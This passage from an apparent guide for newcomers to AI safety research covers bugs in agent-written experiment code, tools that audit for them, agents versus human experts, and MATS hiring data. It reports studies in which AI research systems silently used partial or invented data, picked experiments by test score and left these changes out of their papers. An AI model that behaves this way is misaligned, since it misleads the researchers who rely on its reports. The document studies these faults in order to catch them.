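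These figures don't measure how often a newcomer's agent will make a mistake. They are counts of studies, so a paper that found one logic error in 1,000 programs counts as much as a paper that found 500. The review's functional category also includes some bugs that crash. And 85% of the studies examined OpenAI's GPT models, many of them old by now, mostly on short programming exercises. Only one study covered Claude Code. The review suggests that simple errors became rarer as models improved while logic errors remained, but it warns that researchers have studied some models much more than others.

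Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, came closer to a newcomer's situation. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research task, run experiments on it and write a paper. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented it so that it could not have been in the underlying models' training data.

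The leakage check flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, without telling the systems. When 20% of the labels are wrong, even a program that has learned the rule perfectly scores only about 80%. A much higher score means that the program saw the test labels or that the data was changed. Each system did 20 runs.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, scoring 71% where the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, with three scores of 100%. Luo and colleagues inspected the code and found that the systems had used only part of the data or made up their own, although their instructions included a script for loading the full set. They found no sign that either system had looked at the test labels. The reason recorded in one log was faster training or prototyping. In some cases the finished paper didn't mention the change in data, so a newcomer who read only the paper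 would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to doubt it.

The choice of metric was often arbitrary. The task description offered two equally good accuracy metrics. When it listed one of them first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When it listed the other first, the system reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported something else instead, such as the training loss, in 16 of its 40 runs. Luo and colleagues saw no sign that the systems were picking the more flattering number. The effect on a newcomer is much the same, though, because her result depends on the order in which her instructions list the metrics.

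Luo and colleagues did find selective reporting. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and choose one to develop or report. Researchers should make that choice without looking at the test scores, because even among 20 equally good methods, the one with the best test score looks better than it is. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five finished experiments, then the same sets with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. They made 200 such comparisons for each system.

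| | Chose the best experiment by training and validation | Chose the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | 31.5% | 49.0% |

The fault lies in how the system chooses among these experiments, so their code can be free of errors. An agent that tries ten versions of a probe and reports the best test score makes the same mistake on a small scale.

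These two research systems date from 2025, and one wrote its code with o3-mini, which newcomers no longer use. Both also ran without human supervision. A newcomer who reads the code and counts the rows would have a good chance of noticing that most of her data was missing.

### Whether people write fewer of them

People wrote silent bugs long before they had AI assistants. Samsonau cites Kapoor and Narayanan, who in 2023 documented data leakage that affected 329 papers in 17 fields. He also describes how the economists Reinhart and Rogoff left five countries out of a spreadsheet formula, and how their conclusion about public debt influenced austerity policies. So generated code may be no worse than what a tired doctoral student would write.

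No study seems to have tested this for research code. Gao and colleagues say that most categories of bug in generated code also occur in code written by hand, but they don't compare the rates. Samsonau examined published research code without separating what people wrote from what models wrote.

The nearest comparisons are about ordinary software. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a finding by Tambon and colleagues that 35% of generated code was less robust than human-written code. Missing conditional checks, such as a check for an empty answer, caused over 90% of the weaknesses. Mo argues that in research such gaps may produce wrong results instead of crashes, which is plausible given the parser example. Samsonau cites a finding by Perry and colleagues that developers with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.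 If the same holds for experiments, overconfidence would be a problem even if code written with an assistant had the same error rate as code written without one.

A proper comparison would give researchers the same written experiment plan, let a random half use agents, and have specialists examine all the code without knowing which half it came from. Until someone does this, a newcomer has no good reason to trust handwritten code more than agent-written code, or the reverse. In practice, though, a person who writes a script by hand makes each choice in it and may remember the doubtful ones, while an agent can produce ten scripts in the time it takes to read one.

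### How well models find the bugs

Models can also look for bugs, and two of these studies measured how well. Samsonau built a linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, in this case 66 of them, such as rescaling before the split or accepting a random seed and never using it. For each pattern, a small language model on a local GPU answers a narrow question about the code. Luo and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit research projects for the four faults they studied: the three above and a poor choice of benchmark. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the code and logs.

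The last column of the table shows the share of warnings that pointed to a real fault. The auditor's figure follows from its detection and false-alarm rates, and it applies only to a set in which half the projects had the fault.

| Checker and material | Faults found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Linter, 50 AI-written scripts with 148 planted bugs | 85% | 58% |
| Linter, public notebooks, leakage through rescaling | 100% | 65% |
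| Linter, public notebooks, leakage through repeated testing | 18% | 80% |
| Linter, code from 38 published papers | not measured | 62% |
| Linter, code from 35 further papers | not measured | 54% |
| Auditor, paper alone | 47% | 51% |
| Auditor, paper, code and logs | 78% | 72% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. This is the strongest practical result in either study. Mentors who see only a write-up will also miss most of these faults, so they should ask for the code and the logs. Adding them raised the auditor's detection of leakage from 47% to 83% and cut false alarms from 56% to 22%. But the researchers had planted the leaks and edited the logs to match, so accidental leaks may be harder to find.

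The linter was right 97.7% of the time on its own test files, but far less often on real research code. For published papers, another language model judged whether each warning was right. Only the notebooks had been labelled by people. There the linter found every case of one kind of leakage, few of another, and none of a third, in which training and test data overlap, as with the duplicated statements in the probe example.

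Samsonau reports that 24 of 32 papers had at least one confirmed problem. Many of the patterns concern slow code, or models that won't load on a computer without a GPU, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the papers had false results. Only 5 of the 21 warnings he classed as critical, which include leakage, were confirmed, so at most five of the 32 papers had a confirmed critical problem. The linter may have missed other problems.

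A model wrote the 50 test scripts, each 30 to 60 lines long with two or three bugs chosen in advance. The linter then found 27 other real bugs that weren't in the instructions. Because the model had been told to write faulty code, this isn't a normal error rate, but it shows that a model can add unrequested bugs to a short script.

False alarms matter more in practice than the table suggests, because any given fault is absent from most experiments. Suppose 10 experiments in 100 have a leak, and the auditor performs at its overall rates, finding 78% of faults and raising a false alarm on 30% of clean projects. It will flag about 8 of the 10 with leaks and 27 of the 90 clean ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings will be right. An experienced researcher can dismiss most of the false alarms in a minute or two, but a newcomer may spend a day on one, or change correct code to make the warning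 go away.

Narrow questions help. The linter's question about rescaling includes an explanation of the fault, a description of how it looks in code, and a list of things that are not faults, such as averages the code loads from a settings file. Over three rounds of rewriting the questions, false alarms on published code fell from 408 to 45, while correct warnings fell from 116 to 85. A newcomer can use the same method without installing anything, by asking a model about one fault at a time and describing the harmless cases.

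Both studies used small or old models, and current ones probably do better. The tests are useful either way, because they let her check many of the model's warnings without expert knowledge. If the warning is that statements have leaked from the training set into the test set, she can shuffle the labels by statement and see whether accuracy falls to 50%. If the warning is that the parser miscounts, she can run it on her 25 prepared replies.

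## Practising research judgment as implementation gets cheaper

A newcomer whose code is correct and whose agent reports results accurately can still spend a month on a question that nobody needed answered. Avoiding this takes research judgment, which many people expect to become the scarce skill now that agents write the code. The evidence for this view is stronger for some parts of judgment than for others.

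### The parts of judgment and how quickly each gets feedback

Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people find out whether they did well. The table applies this idea to five parts of judgment, using the deception experiment as the example. The row on predicting single results is an addition to Nanda's list.

| Part | In the deception experiment | When feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting results | Guess how much a sales role will raise the rate of misstated faults | When the run ends |
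| Seeing other explanations | Notice that the grading model may count ordinary sales talk as a lie | Hours for obvious ones, weeks for subtle ones |
| Designing a test that could fail | Add a neutral adviser, to show how often the model simply misreads the description | Days |
| Deciding when to stop | Drop the sales role after several sound tests find no effect | Weeks |
| Choosing a question | Study commission rather than, say, politeness | Months |

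He tells newcomers to first learn the skills that give fast feedback. For skills with slow feedback, he says they should "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking a question from a mentor.

Newcomers have reason to practise predicting the results of runs before they practise choosing research questions, because the feedback comes much sooner. Suppose a newcomer predicts the results of twenty runs, is 70% sure of each prediction, and gets ten right. If her 70% were accurate, she would do that badly only about 5% of the time, so she has fair evidence that she is overconfident. At two runs a day, she finds this out in two weeks. Testing twenty choices of research question, at three months each, would take five years.

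The feedback on questions is also harder to interpret. A good question can fail because of a bug or bad luck, and a newcomer never sees where the questions she rejected would have led. Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones.

### The argument that judgment gains value

The argument has four premises:

- Implementation used to limit how much research people could do.
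- Coding assistants have made implementation plentiful.
- People need judgment to use plentiful implementation well.
- Assistants do not supply judgment as well as they supply code.

The difficulty of implementation limited newcomers, but so did shortages of mentors, jobs and computing power. Even if coding gets easier, the field could still be short of any of these, not only research judgment.

Assistants have made small experiments very cheap to implement. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language models. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, and a separate agent ran them all. When a single agent proposed the experiments, a set of five cost about $15, or $3 per experiment. Careful checking has not become as cheap, and larger experiments still need expensive GPUs.

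The best evidence that judgment matters even when an AI agent writes the code comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026). They had 20 models design experiments for eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data, while one fixed coding agent implemented them all. They then compared how much compute each model and human experts needed to reach a given score. The experts needed about 7% of the compute used by o1, a model from 2024, to match its final result. Since the coding agent was the same throughout, most of that gap must come from which experiments the model chose and what it concluded from them.

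Even when experiments cost $3 each, newcomers still need to choose them well, because running everything makes the results harder to interpret. If a newcomer tests 20 worthless ideas at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a success.

That leaves the premise that assistants are worse at judgment than at code, and here the studies disagree.

### Whether agents can supply the judgment

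The clearest evidence that AI agents can't conduct open-ended AI research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that no agent could have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs.

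The agents did all the engineering, apart from one bug in their own software that the researchers had to fix. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

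The authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The agents were weakest at designing strong tests and deciding when to stop. The personas agent had planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it settled on the first after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on artificial data, and began arguing that no such detector could exist with 110 hours left. A reviewing model identified many of the faults that the authors later named, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing their approach.

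Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They reran the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures. Most importantly, nobody new to either question tried it under the same limits, so the grades don't show how a newcomer would have done.

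Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got a much more favourable result from the same model. They picked ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and set five agents to work on each for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes, receive a score and try again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

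(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised honesty from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every one to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

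For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to write ideas for seven of the failures, and produced 30. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, a problem that a second attempt might fix. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, while the humans supplied roughly four ideas for each failure. If all the methods were equally good, chance alone would put the best of 150 about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one.

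Another of their results, harder to explain away, is that 30 runs started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A researcher's opening suggestion made no measurable difference, but people had already decided which failures to study and how to measure them.

Jaffe and Sherburn's later comparison removes the main objection to Chen's. Their 24 experts could run experiments and revise their work after seeing the results, using the same coding agent and computing budget as the models. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best attempt counted. Claude Opus 5.5 still reached the same score with less than half the computing (a factor of 2.3, confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

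In the favourable studies, people had chosen a score in advance and agents could check it repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues supplied no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's factor fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop fits the pattern, but with only four problems it could be chance, and the experts never faced the hidden version. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much alignment research has no dependable score, so both people and agents may miss systematic errors in work that looks convincing.

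The experts also remained better at telling real effects from noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. None of the experts' submissions contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified.

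Models have also improved at predicting results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reported that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at picking which of two ideas would work better. By October 2026, models forecasting scores in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments had closed half the gap between repeating the last score and the best forecast that random variation allows.

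Agents look weaker when they have to find the question themselves. In Kanke's study, three auditing models and two novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that reviewers thought few researchers would list. The agents' top choice matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, but the experiment the agent wrote first matched it about as often. Models made all these ratings, and Kanke had no human comparison.

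In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. They gave models the literature up to 2025 and checked more than 90,000 proposals against papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. They often addressed the same problems but seldom with the same concrete approaches. In blind ratings, experts placed the models' proposals furthest behind the published ideas on expected success. Human proposals would probably show part of that gap too, since published ideas have already been tried. Several of the models were also small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

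So the premise is doubtful for designing experiments towards a fixed score, where the best agent now beats experts. It is more plausible for choosing questions, deciding whether a score measures the right thing, and noticing that a whole approach has failed. Even there, the human advantage may not last. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025. All the human comparisons used experienced researchers, so a newcomer's judgment may at first be worse than an agent's on every part. She should therefore ask for the agent's suggestions while she practises her own judgment.

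### Whether cheap experiments train judgment

Coding agents could help a newcomer practise research judgment faster by letting her predict the results of more experiments. If she finishes one experiment a week by hand, she makes 12 predictions in 12 weeks. With an agent and one run each working day, she makes 60. The extra runs help only if they teach her different things, and ten runs with slightly different settings may teach her no more than one.

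Agents could also slow a newcomer's development of research judgment. Someone who writes her own data code keeps coming across odd texts and strange values, and some of her later intuition may come from seeing them. The skill-formation trial gives some reason to worry, but it tested knowledge of a programming library, not judgment.

No study seems to have followed newcomers to see which effect is larger. The experts in *TasteVal* designed good experiments without ever seeing the coding agent's code, so people can use judgment without handling the implementation. But these experts had presumably learned that judgment by doing the work themselves. A direct test would be to have half of a group of newcomers write their experiments by hand for three months while the other half use agents, then ask everyone to predict the results of 50 unfamiliar experiments.

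The ordering by feedback tentatively suggests that agents should help most with prediction and test design, because they shorten the wait for a result. They help much less with choosing a question, because its value depends partly on what other researchers later do with the answer. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that being left alone for a while during a PhD can be one of the best ways to learn how.

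### Four exercises to start with the next run

The simplest exercise is to write down a numerical prediction before each run. It should include the expected size of the effect as well as a pass mark, because a pass mark alone can mislead. For example, four groups of Kanke's agents proposed nearly the same experiment. Three set the pass mark at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. The reviewers still read all four results as support for the hypothesis.

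Before the run, the newcomer also lists three other explanations for the result she expects. Here is an invented entry from her log for the happiness vector. She fills in the first five rows before the run and the rest afterwards.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does steering at strength 4 make GPT-2 Small's writing happier than putting a cheerful sentence before each opening? |
| Test | 20 new openings, five continuations each, so 100 texts per method. The rating model scores mood from 1 to 10. |
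| Prediction | Steering leads by 0.8 points (80% range: −0.2 to 1.8). 65% chance that it leads by at least 0.5. |
| Three other explanations if steering leads | I picked a weak sentence. The rating model rewards repeated happy words. Chance. |
| Stopping rule | If the lead is below 0.5 and I find no fault in the test, I stop claiming that steering beats a prompt. |
| Result | Steering 6.8, sentence 7.6. Steering trails by 0.8, with a margin of error of 0.55. |
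| What I found in the texts | The rating model also saw the cheerful sentence. Without it, those texts score 6.7, so steering leads by 0.1. |
| Prediction score | The lead was below 0.5, so (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42. |
| Lesson | Write down exactly which text the rating model will see. |
| Next experiment | Mine: steering at strengths 3, 5 and 6. My mentor's: steering and the sentence together. |

Her corrected result shows no clear difference between the methods, so it still doesn't support her prediction. None of her three explanations accounted for what happened. Nanda advises people exploring something mysterious to put most of their probability on explanations they haven't thought of yet.

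The prediction score is the squared difference between the probability she gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The average over many entries is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so after twenty or thirty entries she should be below that. Kanke's agents averaged 0.192, but on different experiments, so that figure isn't a target for her.

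There is little evidence that keeping such a log improves judgment, though an entry takes only a few minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no change. The model also read more of the literature, which could explain some or all of any gain.

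After each small project, the newcomer holds a post-mortem of at least an hour, as Nanda recommends. She can sort the surprises in her log into bugs, noise and wrong beliefs about the model, since she learns most about her judgment from the wrong beliefs. She should also check whether she stopped at the right time. Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it is fine to leave a problem after two or three dead ends. The agents in Kirgis's study show the danger of giving up too soon, so she should ask whether each test was strong enough to justify stopping.

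The last exercise is to compare her choice of next experiment with a mentor's. Both write down a choice and a reason before they talk. In the log, the mentor's choice is better because either result would be informative. If the two effects add together, steering does something that the sentence doesn't, and if they don't, steering may be redundant. Her choice would mostly refine a number. When they disagree and the experiments take little time and compute, an agent can run both, so she also sees the result of the one she would otherwise have dropped.

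A model is a weak substitute for a mentor. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the set-up allowed for a considered opinion. Kanke also cites *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that models lean strongly towards approval when judging whether research proposals are sound.

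A newcomer without a mentor can practise on recent papers. She reads as far as the first experiment, writes down the result she expects and the experiment she would run next, and then reads on. The authors' next experiment isn't always the best choice, but they usually explain why they ran it, and she can get through several papers in a week.

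## Getting mentored and hired when code is cheap

Coding agents make a first project easier for every applicant, so a finished project gives no one much of an advantage. Entry gets easier only if programmes and employers add places. For example, about 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made roughly 120 offers. If 300 of those applicants had a finished project and every offer went to someone in that group, their average chance would be 40%. If agents raised the number to 600, it would fall to 20%.

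The application figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of analyses of its application records, apparently written internally for staff. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four groups before summer 2026, but Nanda thought his own scholars had become strikingly better. Fellows could have improved without their ratings rising if mentors now expect more from those who have better tools.

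### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. His report is a synthesis of impressions, not a survey, and it covers governance jobs in less depth than technical ones.

The main shortage was senior people who could supervise. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore become very selective and look for people who need little supervision.

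Interviewees also said that senior engineers use agents far better than juniors do. Seniors notice badly designed code and correct it, while juniors often accept it and build something that a colleague later has to rewrite. These are managers' impressions, though they fit the studies in which experienced developers benefited more from agents.

Employers expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. A newcomer who starts in January 2027, takes 18 weeks to ramp up and then completes a 12-week fellowship would be looking for work in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, just as the expected decline begins.

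MATS sorts researchers into three roles, which it first set out in MATS's *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024).

| Role | What the person does | Demand in late 2025 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments and develops ideas quickly within an existing research agenda | The strongest in technical research | Falls as AI takes over execution, except for people with excellent research judgment |
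| Connector | Creates new research agendas, often by linking theory and experiment | Lower, since one founder often sets an organisation's agenda | Rises within two years, according to most of the technical organisations |
| Amplifier | Manages projects, supports researchers and turns technical work into action | Growing, especially in governance | Work with people becomes more important |

The expected changes are employers' guesses, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 report held up. The author told a reader that AI companies still want Iterators but admit that AI will largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years. These companies increasingly look for people who are a mix of Iterator and Connector.

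For now, employers still complain that candidates lack engineering skills. They named machine learning training of the kind bootcamps teach, the ability to find one's way around a large codebase, and the judgment to decide how carefully to write code depending on whether it has to last a week or several years. Newcomers would be making a mistake if they skipped these skills because of a forecast.

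A first experiment with a coding agent is usually a small, new project, so it gives little practice in large codebases. MATS suggests letting fellows contribute to shared codebases. A newcomer outside a programme could fix a small problem in a public library such as Inspect, where the maintainers may review her change. Jobs that involve building safety measures into a company's products are a poor first target, because they require senior software engineers and companies mostly fill them internally.

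### Whether ideas or execution are scarce

The forecast for Connectors assumes that good ideas will be harder to find than people who can carry them out. Some researchers think the opposite, and the two sides debated this in late 2025 when discussing whom MATS should admit.

Those who thought execution was scarce said that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out. They added that alignment experiments increasingly need complex training set-ups and infrastructure, so programmes are right to demand strong technical skills. They also thought that someone with no technical skill can't judge which ideas are realistic.

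Critics of the claim that execution has become the constraint replied that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time, so a long list of projects isn't evidence for it. If mentors' lists resemble one another, the field may also need people who can tell whether the direction they share is useful. One critic said that the field lacks ideas likely to solve alignment.

This is partly a disagreement about what counts as a good idea. The first group means a feasible, useful experiment, and expects progress to come from many of them. The critic meant a plan that might solve the problem, which a mentor can lack even with fifty experiments waiting.

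It is also hard to tell how many ideas are good before anyone has tried them. Because an idea can look novel without leading to better research, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas.

Coding agents can now do much of a mentor's list of small experiments, which weakens the argument that execution is the bottleneck, but only for experiments of that size. Agents are still much worse at writing infrastructure code, so people who can build infrastructure should stay valuable for longer.

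A third view is that the field lacks people to organise the work. On its website in 2026, MATS called the bottleneck "increasingly organizational", though it used the phrase to recruit for its track for founders and field-builders. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that training more Amplifiers was the easiest gain in building the field. This view fits the shortage of supervisors better than the other two. A newcomer who has managed projects or run a laboratory may get in faster by offering that experience than by running one more experiment.

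Anyone else applying in the next year should still prepare as an Iterator, because Iterators are who technical employers are hiring. If the forecasts are right, the judgment she practises on small experiments will also stay valuable longer than her speed at running them.

### What programmes test and what they allow

For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* includes the rule that "LLMs may not be used to write any part of your application", except in work tests or forms that explicitly permit them. MATS monitors for LLM use and may disqualify applicants who break the rule. It had the same rule for summer 2025, before coding agents became as capable as they are now.

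Applicants for experimental research also take one or two assessments of research taste and technical implementation, including a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Mentors can then add their own interviews and work tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), by an applicant for the previous round, describes a coding test called the "applied AI assessment" and a research-taste test. Each took about an hour and a half, and neither seemed easy to prepare for.

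Nanda, who runs his own selection, took the opposite approach in August 2025 and strongly encouraged the use of language models for both code and text. He wanted to see how well applicants would do research with the tools they would really use. He asked them to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem and send him a write-up. They were responsible for the quality of everything they sent, and he warned that he would reject careless model-written text. As well as technical skill, he looked for scepticism, clear writing and a good choice of problem.

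Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream with a five-hour take-home test of research engineering. Applicants considered only for Anthropic's separate Fellows Program did not take it. ARENA has its own coding assessment. Because the tests differ, a newcomer should read the instructions for each one and ask the organisers about AI assistants if the instructions don't mention them.

For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to grade applicants for experimental research, and combined the grades like this:

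score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of technical execution, so it counted for only 17.5% of the total. The larger problem for newcomers was that MATS multiplied the research grade by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the research she applied for. If she had equal grades in everything, this would cut her total by a fifth. MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience, but under this formula they needed better grades in other areas.

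Coding scores are a poor guide to how fellows perform. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), the scores predicted who got in. If one admitted and one rejected applicant were picked at random, the admitted one had the higher score about 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the year. But among fellows, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three successive groups. One applicant, yeedrag (2025), similarly reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* that most people with a perfect 600 are rejected, while some with 480 or 500 get in.

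This doesn't show that coding skill is useless, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. Someone with a low coding score probably got in because of other strengths, which would also raise their ratings and hide any benefit of coding skill. The results do suggest that an applicant who already codes well has little to gain from practising to raise their score by a few points.

An assistant can also make a test of judgment less informative. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) covers 393 applicants who evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS labelled 24 of them "Cheated" for misusing AI tools.

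| Label | Applicants | Average score | Share that a mentor ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The people labelled as cheats scored as well as the top group, so an assessor could not have told them apart by score alone. MATS may also have missed other cheats. Even among people not labelled as cheats, scores predicted mentors' choices only modestly, and nobody yet knows whether they predict good research.

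Using a model to write application answers seems to have hurt applicants a little. In MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026), a detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of applicants. On the most widely answered question, mentors later ranked 5.1% of the people whose text it flagged and 9.7% of those whose text looked human. The flagged answers may simply have been worse, and detectors can wrongly flag people who use a model to correct their English. Readers may also mark such text down. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, a study of hiring outside alignment, found that screeners discounted essays written with a model even though their criteria didn't require it.

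### What counts as evidence of competence

A few years ago, a working repository (a folder of code with the history of its changes) was reasonable evidence that its owner could program, debug and finish something. An agent can now produce the code, tests, charts and a tidy description in an afternoon. The repository still gives an assessor something to ask about, and it may show that an interesting experiment exists, but it no longer shows what its owner can do.

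Employers give the most weight to a reference from someone who has worked with the newcomer and knows how she compares with other researchers. MATS calls this a calibrated reference. Academic references often lack this comparison, and Teichman quotes the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Application records fit what employers say, but there is only weak evidence that having a referee from an AI safety organisation predicts good work. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026), mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with such a referee, against 7.2% of those without one. Those with one had usually worked in the field already, which could explain much of the gap. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) covers 86 fellows from an earlier group. Fellows with such a referee later received slightly higher ratings, 7.65 against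 7.31, but knowing the type of referee did not improve on predictions from reviewers' scores.

A newcomer has to find someone to work with before she can get this kind of reference, which is hard when supervisors are scarce. She might offer to run one small experiment from a researcher's list and show the checks she ran along with the result. Good references from her old field are still worth having. Applicants with a referee from a science or engineering department outside machine learning did slightly better than those without one (9.7% against 8.3%).

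MATS proposes that mentors rate fellows on research taste, speed, communication and independence in a standard evaluation at the end of a fellowship. These four ratings may mostly reflect one opinion. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in mentors' existing ratings. A description of a specific occasion would be more useful, such as when a fellow found a fault in her own best result before anyone asked.

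A newcomer without a well-known referee can show that she understands her code by explaining it unaided. Students who used an agent did much worse on questions about their own programs, so an assessor can use such questions to gauge how much someone has delegated. The assessor learns more by asking what the code does when a verdict is missing than by asking about syntax.

The third kind of evidence is a record of checks and abandoned hypotheses, such as the prediction log. It includes the wrong turns that a polished project usually leaves out, which show how the project's owner reacts to evidence. But an agent can also invent a convincing log, so an assessor should pick an entry and ask about it.

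### Questions for assessors

A mentor can learn a lot in 20 minutes by going through the newcomer's files while her coding assistant is closed. The table uses the deception experiment, which had 24 misstatements and 20 missing verdicts among its 200 sales answers.

| Question | Sign of understanding | Sign of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the 12% come from? | She opens the verdicts, finds the 24 and mentions the 20 without a verdict | She repeats the agent's summary |
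| What if the code dropped the 20? | She works out that the rate rises to 13.3%, and says why that could still be wrong | She can't predict the direction without running it |
| What did the agent get wrong? | She describes a fault and how she found it | She remembers only crashes, or nothing |
| Which explanation did you abandon, and why? | She names the run that changed her mind | Every step led to the final result |
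| What result would have counted against you? | She gives the number she wrote down before the run | She can make any result fit |

One weak answer proves little, because people get nervous and some projects go smoothly. The assessor should also change a detail, since applicants can rehearse a published list. For example, if 30 verdicts were missing instead of 20, dropping them would give 24 out of 170, or 14.1%.

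Programmes that want to see how well people use agents can test that separately. CodePath's *AI301 Readiness Assessment*, for a software course, allows AI tools on a debugging question, because students will use them throughout the course, and bans them on the other. An alignment programme could give everyone the same agent and a small experiment with a planted silent bug, then ask them to explain the result without the agent. The experiment would measure what people can do with help, and the explanation would measure how much of it they understand.

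Nobody seems to have tested whether these questions predict good research. They also can't show whether someone can work independently for months. Some of the employers MATS interviewed thought even a three-month fellowship project was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.
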